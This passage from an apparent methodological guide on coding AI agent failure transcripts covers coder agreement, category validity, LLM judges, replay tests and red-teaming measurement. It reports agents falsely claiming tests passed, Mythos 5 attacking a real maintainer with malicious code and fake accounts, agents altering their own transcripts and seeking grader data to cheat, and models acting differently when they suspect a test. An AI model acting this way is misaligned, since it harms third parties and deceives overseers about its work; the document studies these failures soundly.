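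It also can't show whether coders agree on invalid tool calls, because these were never the critical failure in runs from those three sources. The 45 runs that the annotators coded entirely under frozen definitions would have been a better test, but *AgentRx* reports agreement only for the 30.

Scores like these are useful to the team while it works, because they show whether the last revision helped. They are weak evidence that anyone else could use the codebook. To test that, coders should apply fixed definitions to new transcripts, and at least some of the coders should be people who didn't write the definitions.

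In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for finding the cause of failures in multi-agent systems, three annotators first worked independently. Their α was 0.72 for which agent was responsible and 0.64 for which step was decisive. They then discussed the uncertain cases until all the final labels were unanimous, so an agreement score calculated after discussion would have been 1. The paper rightly reports the first-round figures.

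### New material and other coders

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, came closer to a proper test of agreement. They studied 695 published incidents in which an AI agent failed the people using or encountering it, such as a coding agent that deleted a company's database during a freeze on changes. Two of the researchers developed 12 failure modes from a random sample of 200 incidents and revised them over more than 16 rounds. They waited until the codebook had stabilised before independently coding 139 incidents to measure agreement.

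The κ values reported for each mode range from 0.74 to 0.93. The lowest is for "accumulated behavioral drift", where an agent gradually departs from its role or from what the user wants. This makes sense, since a coder has to compare an agent's behaviour over time to see drift. The highest is for "unclear agent role", where people don't know that they are dealing with an AI or what its role is.

One limit of this test is that the two coders had written the codebook and spent those 16 rounds learning how the other thought. The paper doesn't say whether the 139 incidents overlapped with the 200 used for development. If the authors drew them at random from the whole collection, the coders would already have seen about 40 of them. Another limit is that some of the scores must rest on few cases. "Limited visibility", where users can't tell what the agent is doing, applies to 38 of the 695 incidents,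 so a random 139 would contain about eight. Its κ of 0.85 could mean that both coders marked the same six incidents and each marked one more that the other didn't. If each had marked two more instead of one, κ would be 0.73.

Incident reports are also easier to code than transcripts, because a journalist or user has already noticed the failure and described it in a few paragraphs. In a transcript, the company's coders have to find the failure among hundreds of steps.

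In *Repair or Resample?*, a different team (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied four broad categories from MAST to 536 new failures on web tasks. Three annotators practised on examples with known labels and then coded every failure independently. Fleiss' κ for the main category of each failure was 0.62.

Luan and colleagues used four merged categories instead of the 14 modes and made annotators choose one main category per failure, even when two fit, so their score doesn't show that MAST's own 0.88 was wrong. But a company should expect a similar score when it gives its own staff categories borrowed from a paper. Their score is also far more stable than one from five or 15 transcripts because the sample is bigger.

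Agreement was lowest, with a κ of 0.374, for the category covering runs in which the agents repeat themselves or stop making progress. Coders presumably struggle to decide when a retry becomes a failure, even though repetition sounds easy to see and step repetition is the most common mode in the MAST data. An agent that searches three times with slightly different words may be stuck or may be doing its job. Luan and colleagues responded by writing an explicit rule for this category.

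### Which judgements coders disagree about

Coders tend to agree less when they have to judge what an agent should have thought. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out 100 scientific research tasks from the first idea to the written report. Three experts labelled a sample of 50 transcripts using a taxonomy of 45 failure patterns. They reached a κ of 0.85 in the last of five rounds of labelling and revision.

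The authors warn that agreement wasn't equally good throughout. Coders can more easily agree on failures that leave concrete evidence. In one run, the agent left out two pairs of brackets, which made its results file unreadable, and any coder can confirm this by opening the file. In another, an agent's calculation implied that a kind of battery wear was practically undetectable, which contradicted the paper it was working from. The agent announced this as a critical finding, but the cause was a tenfold error in its units. To apply the code "skeptical reasoning deficit", a coder has to decide that a careful researcher would have suspected the program first.

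Fei and colleagues therefore treat their figures for "cognitive depth and adaptability" as less certain. They don't publish separate agreement scores, so readers can't tell how much less certain these figures are. This matters because their main conclusion, that agents fail to check and question their own work, depends partly on such judgements.

Pooling the patterns into one score may also inflate the 0.85. The most common pattern appears in 82.5% of the 800 transcripts and the rarest in only one. If the score combines all 45 patterns, two coders who guessed at random but used each pattern at its usual rate would already reach a κ of about 0.25.

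Concrete evidence doesn't guarantee agreement, though. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two agents different parts of a puzzle and let them talk until they had an answer. Four experts then read 100 of the conversations and answered four yes/no questions about each, without knowing which models took part or how well they scored.

| Question about the conversation | Fleiss' κ | Lowest pair of experts | Highest pair of experts |
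|---|---|---|---|
| Did every claim come from information that an agent had? | 0.398 | 0.306 | 0.494 |
| Did an agent ask the other for a specific fact? | 0.650 | 0.467 | 0.772 |
| Did the agents combine their information before the decisive claim? | 0.694 | 0.608 | 0.832 |
| Did the receiving agent rework the answer before the conversation ended? | 0.567 | 0.368 | 0.696 |

The first question has the lowest score, even though it sounds the most factual. An expert has to check every value in a long chain of deductions before answering yes, because a single invented number changes the answer. An expert who overlooks that number will disagree with one who finds it, even if both understand the definition. The company's own code has the same problem, because a coder has to search the whole run to confirm that no check took place. A tool that lists every test command and edit in a run might reduce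 this kind of disagreement, but a better definition won't help much.

Sun and colleagues describe agreement on all four questions as moderate to substantial. On the scale they cite, moderate begins at 0.40, so the first question, at 0.398, falls just short. That difference doesn't matter in practice, which is another reason not to put much weight on labels such as "moderate".

The last two columns matter more because they show how κ varied between pairs of experts. When judging whether the receiving agent reworked the answer, one pair had a κ of 0.368 and another had 0.696, even though both used the same guideline and conversations. If Sun and colleagues had hired only two experts, they could have reported either figure. Most studies of agent failures that use two coders can't show how much their score depends on who those coders were.

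Coders also find it hard to agree on where a run went wrong. *CodeTracer* (2026) worked backwards from the failing test to the decision that caused the failure. Two authors independently coded a random 15% of the runs, with a κ of 0.73 for the critical step. Luan and colleagues' three annotators all chose the same step in 74% of failures, and at least two did in 96%. All three agreed on every part of the annotation in only 39%. A taxonomy with strong agreement on categories may therefore still be unreliable about when failures begin.

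### Should qualitative researchers report agreement at all?

Some qualitative researchers think agreement scores should not be used in their work. Braun and Clarke argue that themes depend on the analyst's interpretation. If so, there is no reason to expect two analysts to arrive at the same themes, and a low κ is not a sign of bad research. Reporting a score can also make an exploratory study look more exact than it is.

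Pursuing a high score can also change what researchers look for if they narrow the rules to get it, as Baden and colleagues warn. The company could easily get a higher κ by returning to its first draft entry, which two coders applied in perfect agreement while missing 8 of the 17 real cases.

Supporters of reporting agreement answer that readers otherwise have to take the coding on trust. Asking a second person to apply the codes also exposes unwritten rules, whatever the score, as D.L.'s disagreement over run 7731 did. MAST's annotators spent ten hours resolving their disagreements, which probably improved the definitions more than the final score of 0.88 indicates.

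Knowing what the labels are for resolves much of the dispute. While the engineer is still reading runs and inventing codes, κ isn't useful because the codes will soon change. If a single expert does the coding, as Husain and Shankar recommend, there is no second coder to compare with. But when the company announces that about 590 of its 10,000 runs contain a false claim of verification, it implies that another competent reader would find roughly the same number, and it should give readers some evidence of that. Any published taxonomy that reports percentages needs the same kind of evidence.

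An agreement score can suit some parts of a taxonomy and not others. For example, the company could report κ for its individual codes, but present the category "misreports its own work" as its interpretation and give its reasons.

### Keeping the disagreements

Teams usually resolve disagreements before they publish, by taking a majority vote, discussing each case until everyone agrees, or letting a senior coder decide. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that this discards information. Three annotators marked the steps they thought had caused a failure. All three marked only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, two marked 27.8%, and a single annotator marked the other 56.1%, which a majority vote would have deleted. The paper concludes that the cause of a failure depends on the annotator's perspective, and its benchmark keeps all the perspectives.

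That is a reasonable explanation for some of the disagreement. If a coordinating agent gives a vague instruction and another agent misreads it, one annotator may reasonably blame the instruction and another the misreading. But when only one annotator marks a step, the other two may also have missed it, perhaps because they were tired. The percentages don't show which happened. Luan and colleagues' study suggests that oversights are common. A fourth annotator, who reviewed each failure and could overrule the other three, added 123 category labels, 86 of them for repeated or stalled progress.

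The company can find out by asking R.K. and D.L. to review each other's labels. Each would look at the three runs that only the other had marked, and accept or reject the label. If R.K. says, "I missed the edit at step 42", that was a slip, and the team corrects the label. If they applied different rules, the definition needs work and someone should write a memo. If they agree on the facts and the rule but still disagree about the run, the team should keep both labels, with both reasons.

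Researchers should keep the original labels in every case, because a corrected set always looks more consistent than the coding was. Luan and colleagues publish all three initial annotations alongside the final ones, so others can recalculate the agreement or resolve the disagreements differently.

Keeping both sets of labels also shows roughly how much the disagreements matter. R.K. and D.L. marked the same 4 of the 100 runs, and only one of them marked each of another 6. The failure rate in the sample is therefore between 4% and 10%, depending on who is right about those 6 and assuming both coders were right wherever they agreed.

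## Do the categories describe how systems really fail?

R.K. and D.L. could agree on all 100 transcripts and still be counting the wrong thing, in which case social scientists would say their code lacked construct validity. A valid failure category includes the cases it is meant to cover and excludes those that belong to neighbouring categories. If its name implies a cause, that cause should also hold up when tested.

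The company's draft entry failed the first requirement because it caught only 9 of the 17 real cases. The company can check later versions with cases whose correct label it already knows. It could copy 20 runs in which the agent tested its final code and truthfully said so, delete the test command and its output from the copies, and mix them in with the transcripts the coders read. The coders should mark all 20. This checks only for the kinds of case the company thought of, so it doesn't replace reading real transcripts.

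The label "claims a check that was not done" doesn't name a cause. If the company used a label that did, such as "runs out of time to test", it would have to verify that this was really the cause.

### When two categories fit the same failure

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, set out to measure "Compositional Collapse". In this failure, a model mentions a part of the problem that the answer depends on, such as a rate that changes partway through, and then drops or misapplies that part.

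Beesetty analysed 2,316 records of twelve models attempting maths word problems in eleven languages, of which 1,546 were failures. A single model, Claude Sonnet 5, acted as the inspector, comparing each solution with the correct answer. It quoted any evidence of Collapse, "Reasoning Drift" (the early steps are right but a later error spreads through the rest) or "Format Instability" (the layout of the output breaks). Failures with no evidence for any of these went into a leftover category.

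The inspector could find evidence for several categories in one solution, but the classifier gave each failure only one label. It checked the categories in a fixed order, starting with Collapse, and stopped at the first match. Collapse was the most common label for all twelve models.

However, 50.1% of the failures had evidence for more than one category, and nearly all of those combined Collapse and Drift:

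| Evidence in the solution | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Both Collapse and Drift | 49.2% |
| Collapse only | 26.4% |
| Drift only | 14.9% |
| None of the three categories | 8.5% |
| A format failure along with another category | 0.9% |

Collapse accounts for 76.4% of failures if the classifier tests for it first, but only 26.4% if it tests for it last, because failures that also fit another category are then assigned to that category. Drift's share varies in the same way, from 14.9% to 64.7%. The tests can run in six possible orders, and Collapse and Drift are each the most common category in three of them. Swapping the order of the Collapse and Drift tests changed the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models.

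Collapse and Drift overlap because the definition of Collapse covers what went wrong, while that of Drift covers when. A model that starts well and later drops a clause fits both, so there is no good reason to make a classifier choose between them. Asking about each separately would have kept both pieces of information.

Forcing a choice also makes comparisons between models unfair, because some models' failures fit more than one category more often than others' do. Only 10.9% of Claude Sonnet 5's failures had evidence for more than one category, compared with 72.3% for Neural-Chat-7b, the least accurate model. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the inspector, and it was the only model whose most common failure stayed the same after the swap. Its mistakes may have been easier to classify, or it may have judged its own work differently, and Beesetty's design can't separate these explanations.

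Agent taxonomies have similar overlaps. Run 1840, where the agent counted an empty test run as a pass, could fit three of MAST's failure modes. The company should let its coders apply every code that fits and report how often each pair of codes occurs together. If it needs one label per run for a chart, it should state the order of preference among codes and check whether another order changes the ranking.

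### A category that people and the judge understood differently

Beesetty then asked native speakers of all eleven languages to read 179 of the solutions. They agreed with the inspector almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct (κ = 0.932), but barely better than chance on whether a wrong answer showed Collapse (κ = 0.093). The readers marked Collapse in 36.6% of the 142 answers they judged wrong, and the inspector marked it in 66.2%.

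Such a low score could mean that Collapse was too vague for anyone to apply. To check, Beesetty had a different native speaker of each language read the same 142 solutions without seeing the earlier labels. The new readers answered "unclear" for 21 and gave a definite answer for the other 121. Beesetty also reran the inspector model with the human readers' instructions.

| Who labelled Collapse | Solutions compared | κ |
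|---|---|---|
| First and second human readers | 121 | 0.659 |
| First human readers and the original inspector | 121 | 0.074 |
| Second human readers and the original inspector | 121 | 0.094 |
| Second human readers and the original inspector, on the solutions that the re-instructed model also labelled definitely | 106 | 0.147 |
| Second human readers and the same model with the human instructions | 106 | 0.636 |

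The people could apply the category fairly consistently, and so could the model once it had their instructions. The original prompt was therefore responsible for most of the disagreement. It differed from the human instructions in four ways:

- It counted a part of the problem that the model had "noticed or invented", while the human version counted only what the model had noticed.
- It asked for evidence of every failure mode, while people answered one yes/no question about an answer they had already judged wrong.
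- It gave no example, while people saw one.
- It told the inspector to judge against the reference answer.

Beesetty changed all four differences at once, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. The first difference alone means that the inspector and the readers had different definitions of Collapse, so they could have disagreed even if each applied its own definition correctly.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using the original prompt, agreed more with the inspector (κ = 0.333) than with either group of readers (κ = 0.064 and 0.090). Someone who checked the inspector only against DeepSeek might have concluded that the category was hard but usable, and missed that both models marked it far more often than people did.

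### A faulty question that looked like a faulty model

Some of the inspector's extra Collapse labels came from mistakes in the test. In one problem, Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", and the model must find what percentage of all the puppies are spotted. The correct answer is 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out "with spots". A model that read the translation carefully would not count Ibrahim's 702 puppies as spotted and would answer 99 out of 900, or 11%.

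The test marked that answer wrong. In one case the inspector also faulted the model for how it treated Ibrahim's puppies, although the model had followed the text it was given. The inspector marked Collapse 27 times on the 32 Bengali and Chinese solutions to this problem and a second version of it, while the two groups of human readers marked it 4 and 8 times. One reader explained, unprompted, that the text never mentioned spots.

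Beesetty found the error by looking at where the inspector and the readers disagreed. The inspector marked Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first readers overall, but 4.18 times as often in the round that contained the two puppy problems and only 1.17 times as often everywhere else. The translation error doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Outside that round, the inspector and the readers marked Collapse at similar rates but often in different solutions, so κ was still only 0.180.

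An automatic check had missed the error because it compared the numbers in each translation, and the number 13 was still there. The same check did catch an error in a Chinese problem, which described every apartment as vacant when the source said eight were vacant in each of five complexes. That error changed the answer from 40 to 500.

The faulty airline tasks that Kirgis and colleagues found could mislead a coder in the same way. If the reference answer breaks the airline's policy, an agent that follows the policy fails the task, and a coder who trusts the grader will look for something the agent did wrong. The company's codebook needs a "faulty task" code, and coders should consider it before they blame the agent.

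### What the study supports, and four checks

Beesetty studied one category and one inspector prompt. The 2,316 records came from only eight school maths problems, repeated with different numbers and in different languages. Any scheme that picks one label through ordered tests could be sensitive to the order of the tests, but whether taxonomies of agent failures are equally sensitive is unknown.

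The human evidence is also limited. Each language had one reader per round, so a language may look unusual only because its reader was strict. Beesetty personally read the Telugu solutions in the first round. Both groups of readers saw the same example and may have agreed partly because they copied its narrow interpretation of the category. Their κ of 0.659 also leaves out the 21 unclear cases, and counting those as Collapse would lower it to 0.467. The study shows that people could reproduce each other's labels and the inspector couldn't, but without a set of correct labels it can't show that the people were right.

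The ranking of models can still be right even when agreement on individual solutions is low, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Beesetty's sample was too small to test this.

The paper recommends four checks before anyone compares failure rates between models:

1. Change the order of the tests. If the most common category changes, report a figure that doesn't depend on the order, such as the share of failures with any evidence for each category.
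2. Report how often several categories fit the same failure.
3. Have people label a sample, and include the difficult cases.
4. If the judge uses a category more often than people do, read the cases responsible before reporting the difference as a bias in the judge.

The third check nearly went wrong in Beesetty's own study. The models performed well in the first six languages to come back. In those, the inspector and the readers marked Collapse at almost the same rate, 62.1% and 58.6%. If Beesetty had stopped there, the translation error would probably have gone unnoticed.

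The first two checks take almost no extra work because they reuse existing labels, and they are also the easiest to misread as proof of accuracy. For example, reporting that 76.4% of failures have some evidence of Collapse removes the effect of test order, but that figure still comes from an inspector that marked Collapse much more often than the human readers did.

### What a transcript can prove

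These checks can reveal overlapping categories and bad instructions, but not why a model failed. Even using the label "Collapse" requires assuming that the model noticed something, and the only evidence is that the model wrote it down. Beesetty leaves it to other research to determine whether a written step reflects the computation behind the answer.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows why this matters for a failure taxonomy. In July 2026, the institute gave agents a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code.

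In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. A coder who took this at face value might label it "mistakes real people for simulated ones", while a more sceptical coder might choose "finds a reason to continue with a harmful plan". The choice matters because an agent that was honestly mistaken should stop when it gets better information.

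In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for its conclusions. For example, it often concluded that the project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses an AI assistant could have the same file, so it doesn't favour either conclusion. The researchers listed 15 types of justification they considered clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 gave these more often than any other model they tested when asked whether the maintainer was real.

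All the clearly invalid justifications supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary carelessness should produce some errors in the other direction too, so this pattern fits the sceptical label better. But the researchers knew the maintainer was real, and they may have been less critical of weak arguments for the right answer.

A lack of stated reasoning is also hard to interpret. Among runs in which a model went ahead with the attack, the share with any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems ranged from 11% to 57% across models. In the other runs, the model may not have considered harm, or may have considered it without writing that down. The transcript can therefore support a code such as "does not mention possible harm" but not "does not consider possible harm."

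Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack in these experiments, and the researchers think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often to trust the results. If the company finds no cases of a failure in a model that often writes about being tested, it has learned little about how that model behaves when it thinks the work is real.

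Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model describes its surroundings as simulated. One reason is that Mythos 5 wrongly described its surroundings this way in the original incident.

The company could code behaviour and causes in separate columns. The first column would contain codes such as "claims a check that was not done". The second would contain the suspected cause and the evidence for it, such as a reason the agent gave or the result of an experiment. Later readers could then reject an explanation without recoding the behaviour.

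### When the record is incomplete

So far the company has assumed that its transcripts are complete. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how investigators can test that assumption. METR, an independent evaluator, examined an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Its three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and a separate record of messages the agents had posted for one another.

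METR picked 100 messages at random and looked in its data for the action that had produced each one. It found the action for 93 and a likely author for nearly all the others. Taking other gaps into account, METR estimated that its data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The check had been even more useful earlier, when METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the attack. It showed that those transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity.

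METR also found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and it could not rule out changes that were harder to spot.

The company can run a similar check by comparing its transcripts with a record that the agent can't edit, such as a protected history of changes to the code. It would draw 100 changes at random from that history and look for each one in the transcripts. If ten are missing, some of the runs that seem to lack a test may have included one that the transcript didn't record.

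The investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises, so they gave most of the reading to AI analysts, which METR describes as often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an analyst failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. This kind of error is especially harmful to a taxonomy of causes, because the failure is then categorized by the agent's own account of it.

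METR's figures on motives have the same weakness as Beesetty's ordered labels. The analysts applied 367 tags to the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack, or almost four per agent. They tagged 97 agents as wanting information about the program that scored the test, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other runs. When they had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the first for about 60% of the agents and the second for 30%. METR warns that the two were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to inspect the labels carefully. The tags show that most agents expressed both interests, but the split between 60% and 30% may depend mostly on how the analysts chose when both applied.

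In a separate analysis, METR sorted the agents' messages by project. Its classifier was very unreliable at separating two broad kinds of cheating, so METR merged them. That was better than publishing separate numbers that nobody could defend, but it hides a distinction that might matter for repairs. Beesetty's experiment suggests having two people label a sample from a written definition before merging the categories. If they agree, the categories are probably usable and the classifier needs better instructions. If they don't, merging makes more sense.

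### Replaying a run with one thing changed

A more direct way to test a suspected cause is to rerun the agent from a point before the failure with that cause changed. If the failure happens less often than in reruns without the change, the cause probably mattered.

Sometimes ordinary records allow a rough version of this comparison. AISI's *Incident Report* describes some runs in which a faulty task description led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. The faulty description may have made agents more likely to break the rules, but it can't be the whole explanation, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

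In a controlled version, Järviniemi and colleagues stopped the Mythos 5 transcript just before the agent submitted the malicious code and had the model summarise its work so far, as agents often do when a run becomes too long for their context window. They edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The agent continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator wrote the replies to its commands, so nothing reached the real internet. In separate trials, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and what the exercise allowed.

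With about four edits, most of Mythos 5's responses described the attack as harmful and outside the rules. But even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every replay. This is strong evidence that the label "mistakes real people for simulated ones" does not fully explain the attack. If a lack of information had caused it, the extra information should have made it less common.

The researchers then kept the 16 edits and added a section telling the agent not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. This is the cleanest comparison of the set because only the added section changed. It suggests that the agent responded much more to a direct prohibition than to evidence that someone would get hurt. The institute's earlier report had noted that nobody told the agent to avoid targeting people in this way. Three attacks in 25 replays is still worrying, and with so few replays the true rate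 could be between about 3% and 31%.

Several explanations remain open. The replays were simulated, so Mythos 5 may have doubted the edits indicating otherwise. A blunt prohibition in the summary may have made it suspect a test and so behave more cautiously. The answers to direct questions came from separate trials, so they don't prove what the model believed while it was attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't test this without details of the training.

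The number of models whose actions contradicted their words also depended on the question. When the researchers asked about harm to real people, six of the seven models they tested often attacked despite saying that the attack would cause harm. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models clearly acted against what they said. A category called "acts against its own stated judgement" would therefore need to specify which question the model was asked.

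The company could use replays to find out whether slow tests lead to false claims of verification. Suppose it takes 40 runs in which the agent made such a claim and had little time left. It restarts each run from the last edit to the code, five times with the original time limit and five times with twice as much time:

| Time limit | Replays | Replays with a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 120 (60%) |
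| Doubled | 200 | 50 (25%) |

The extra time reduced the share of replays with a false claim from 60% to 25%. Without the unchanged replays, the company might have thought the share fell from 100% to 25%, because all 40 original runs contained a false claim. But agents behave partly at random, and 40% of the unchanged replays contained no false claim. Whenever analysts choose runs because they failed, some will succeed when replayed unchanged.

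The company also shouldn't treat the 400 replays as independent runs. Five replays from the same starting point will tend to resemble each other, so the company should base its uncertainty calculation on the 40 original runs.

The result would show that time pressure contributes to false claims in runs like these. It wouldn't show how much time pressure contributes across all 10,000 runs, because the company chose runs that were short of time. It also wouldn't explain the 25% that remained. To test whether time pressure can cause false claims in runs that had none, the company could repeat runs that ended in honest reports with a shorter time limit.

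### Repairing the supposed cause

A company can also fix the suspected cause in all new runs and see whether the failure becomes less common. This avoids the artificial conditions of a replay, but a fix often changes several things at once.

When Cemri and colleagues clarified the roles of ChatDev's agents, the success rate rose by 9.4 percentage points, which was only three more tasks. Even if the change broke no task that had worked before, a gain that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25).

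A larger gain would still not prove that unclear roles caused the original failures. New instructions might help because they are more detailed, or because they lead the agents to spend longer on the task. A fairer test would compare the new instructions with equally detailed ones that leave the roles unchanged.

The success rate is also an indirect measure of whether the repair worked. It might not rise even after a successful repair, because an agent that no longer confuses its role may fail for another reason. In the engineer's first example, the run had already passed, so a repair that made the agent report honestly would leave the pass rate unchanged. To test the repair more directly, coders should apply the same frozen codebook to runs from before and after the change, without knowing which are which. If unclear roles were the problem, failures in that category should fall more than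 unrelated ones.

Some repairs work whatever the cause of the failure. If the company's software automatically ran the tests after the agent's last edit and put the results in the final report, false claims about test results would nearly disappear, whether the agent had been short of time, had forgotten to test, or had learned that confident reports earn better ratings. That might be the best repair, but the company would not learn from it which explanation was right.

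## What changes when the transcripts come from red teaming?

The company's 10,000 runs came from ordinary programming tasks, which nobody had designed to make the agent fail. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system misbehave so that its developers can fix the weaknesses. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to military war games, in which a "red team" played the enemy. It later spread to cybersecurity and then to AI.

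Red-team transcripts differ from ordinary ones in three ways that matter to coders. Testers choose inputs they expect to cause failures, so the number of failures depends on the testers' effort as well as on the model. Whether a response is a failure often depends on a policy or on someone's view of harm. Coders also have to describe what the tester tried as well as what the model did.

### Counts reflect what the testers tried

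*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attempts by 324 crowdworkers to make language models say harmful things. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attempts. Some saved time by reusing one sentence with a few words changed, so a failure could become common in the data because one worker had found an easy way to repeat it. The researchers saw no attempts to obtain harmful computer code, even though the models were trained partly on code. A taxonomy built from these transcripts would therefore have no category for harmful code, but that wouldn't show the models were safe in this respect.

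The procedure also raised the failure rate, because at each turn the tester saw two responses and chose the more harmful one. If a model gives a harmful response 10% of the time, at least one of two independent responses will be harmful 19% of the time.

Comparisons between models are more reliable, because the researchers assigned testers to models at random. But 46% of the attempts targeted a single model, so its failures have a large effect on any pooled count.

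Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, tried to control what testers did. A program wrote instructions for each conversation, choosing at random which rule the tester should try to make the model break, how hard to push and, for some rules, which demographic group to target. The researchers then compared the topics of these conversations with those from three other sources: Ganguli and colleagues' data, a red-teaming event at the hacker conference DEF CON, and real conversations in which users had flagged bad behaviour by a model. Four of the 20 topics show how much the sources differed:

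| Topic | Ganguli and colleagues | DEF CON | Weidinger and colleagues | Flagged by real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Account passwords and security | Under 1% | 12% | Under 1% | 3% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | Under 1% | 1% | 30% |

Bias is the most common topic in the STAR conversations because testers were instructed to cover it. None of the red-teaming datasets resembles the conversations that real users flagged, although this may be partly because the systems differed. For example, STAR's testers could not upload files.

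Random instructions do allow some comparisons within the STAR data. The researchers found that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Testers' preferences can't easily explain this, because the testers did not choose whom to target.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on how many times each request is tried. If a request gets a harmful response 1% of the time, 392 tries will produce at least one about 98% of the time. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack method had 392 responses per request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while the other had only one. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but much of that gap could come from the extra tries.

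Chouldechova and colleagues add that many red-teaming exercises are meant only as an "existence proof" that a failure can happen. Used this way, red teaming resembles theoretical sampling, which is good for discovering kinds of failure but not for measuring how often each one occurs. Most practitioners also seem to see red teaming as discovery. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 of them, and 20 described it as a search through a huge space of possible prompts.

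### Who decides what is harmful

Ganguli and colleagues left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective. They later had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the transcripts on how successfully the tester had made the assistant "say something bad". Agreement among the original testers and the reviewers together (Fleiss' κ) was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 after the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Among the reviewers alone, yes/no agreement was 0.55. The testers may have judged differently because they knew what they had been aiming for.

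A written policy helps only if the test requests match what it prohibits. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests that an earlier study had used to test OpenAI's ban on certain political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one request, clearly be allowed for two, and be borderline for seven. A model that answered all ten would get a 100% failure rate, even though it had clearly broken the policy only once.

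Many red-teaming researchers don't develop their own definition of harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Five developed their own definition and 23 gave none. Most of the others took one from earlier work or left the decision to an automatic evaluator.

To see how much this matters, they applied eight evaluators from those papers to the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. The evaluators counted between 1.9% and 7.7% of a model's responses as successful attacks. One evaluator found more than twice as many successes against Llama 2 as against Llama 3, and another found the reverse. By the first author's labels, the models hardly differed (4.2% and 5.0%). Those labels are one person's judgement, so they can't establish which evaluator was right.

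Some evaluators made mistakes, such as flagging refusals that mentioned bombs. Others applied different standards. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged the story as violent and two others treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues suggest that evaluators differ in how much weight they give to whether the model did what the request asked and whether its output could cause harm. The pirate story arguably meets the request but seems unlikely to hurt anyone.

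### Separate codes for the tester, the model and the severity

Annotators can also confuse the tester's behaviour with the model's. Some of Weidinger and colleagues' annotators disagreed about conversations in which the model followed the rule at first but later produced harmful content. Some of them blamed the tester for tricking or forcing the model. Two annotators could therefore agree on what happened and still give different labels.

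Suppose the company red-teams its coding agent to see whether it will claim to have run a check that it did not run. A tester asks the agent to fix a small program that suggests lunches, then says that the release note has to go out immediately. The agent tells the tester that it has not run the tests, but it writes in the release note that all tests pass.

A coder might create the category "pressured into a dangerous false report". The pressure comes from the tester, the false report comes from the agent, and the danger depends on what the program does. This exchange doesn't fit, because a bad lunch suggestion isn't dangerous. The coder would have to stretch the category or leave out a clear false report. Separate codes avoid the problem, as some variations on the exchange show:

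| Exchange | Tester strategy | Model response | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original exchange | Time pressure | Claims a check that was not done | Low |
| The tester applies the same pressure, but the agent runs the tests and reports the result correctly | Time pressure | Reports accurately | None |
| The tester applies no pressure, but the agent makes the same false claim | Ordinary request | Claims a check that was not done | Low |
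| The tester applies the same pressure and the agent makes the same false claim, but the program calculates drug doses | Time pressure | Claims a check that was not done | High |

Only the exchange about drug doses fits the mixed category, although three of the four contain the same false claim.

Separate codes also let the company test whether pressure changes the agent's behavior. Suppose the agent makes false claims in 30 of 100 exchanges with time pressure and 10 of 100 without it. If the company assigned pressure to tasks at random, this is good evidence that pressure makes false claims more common. But if the testers decided when to apply it, they may have used it mostly on tasks where the agent was already struggling, which could also explain the difference.

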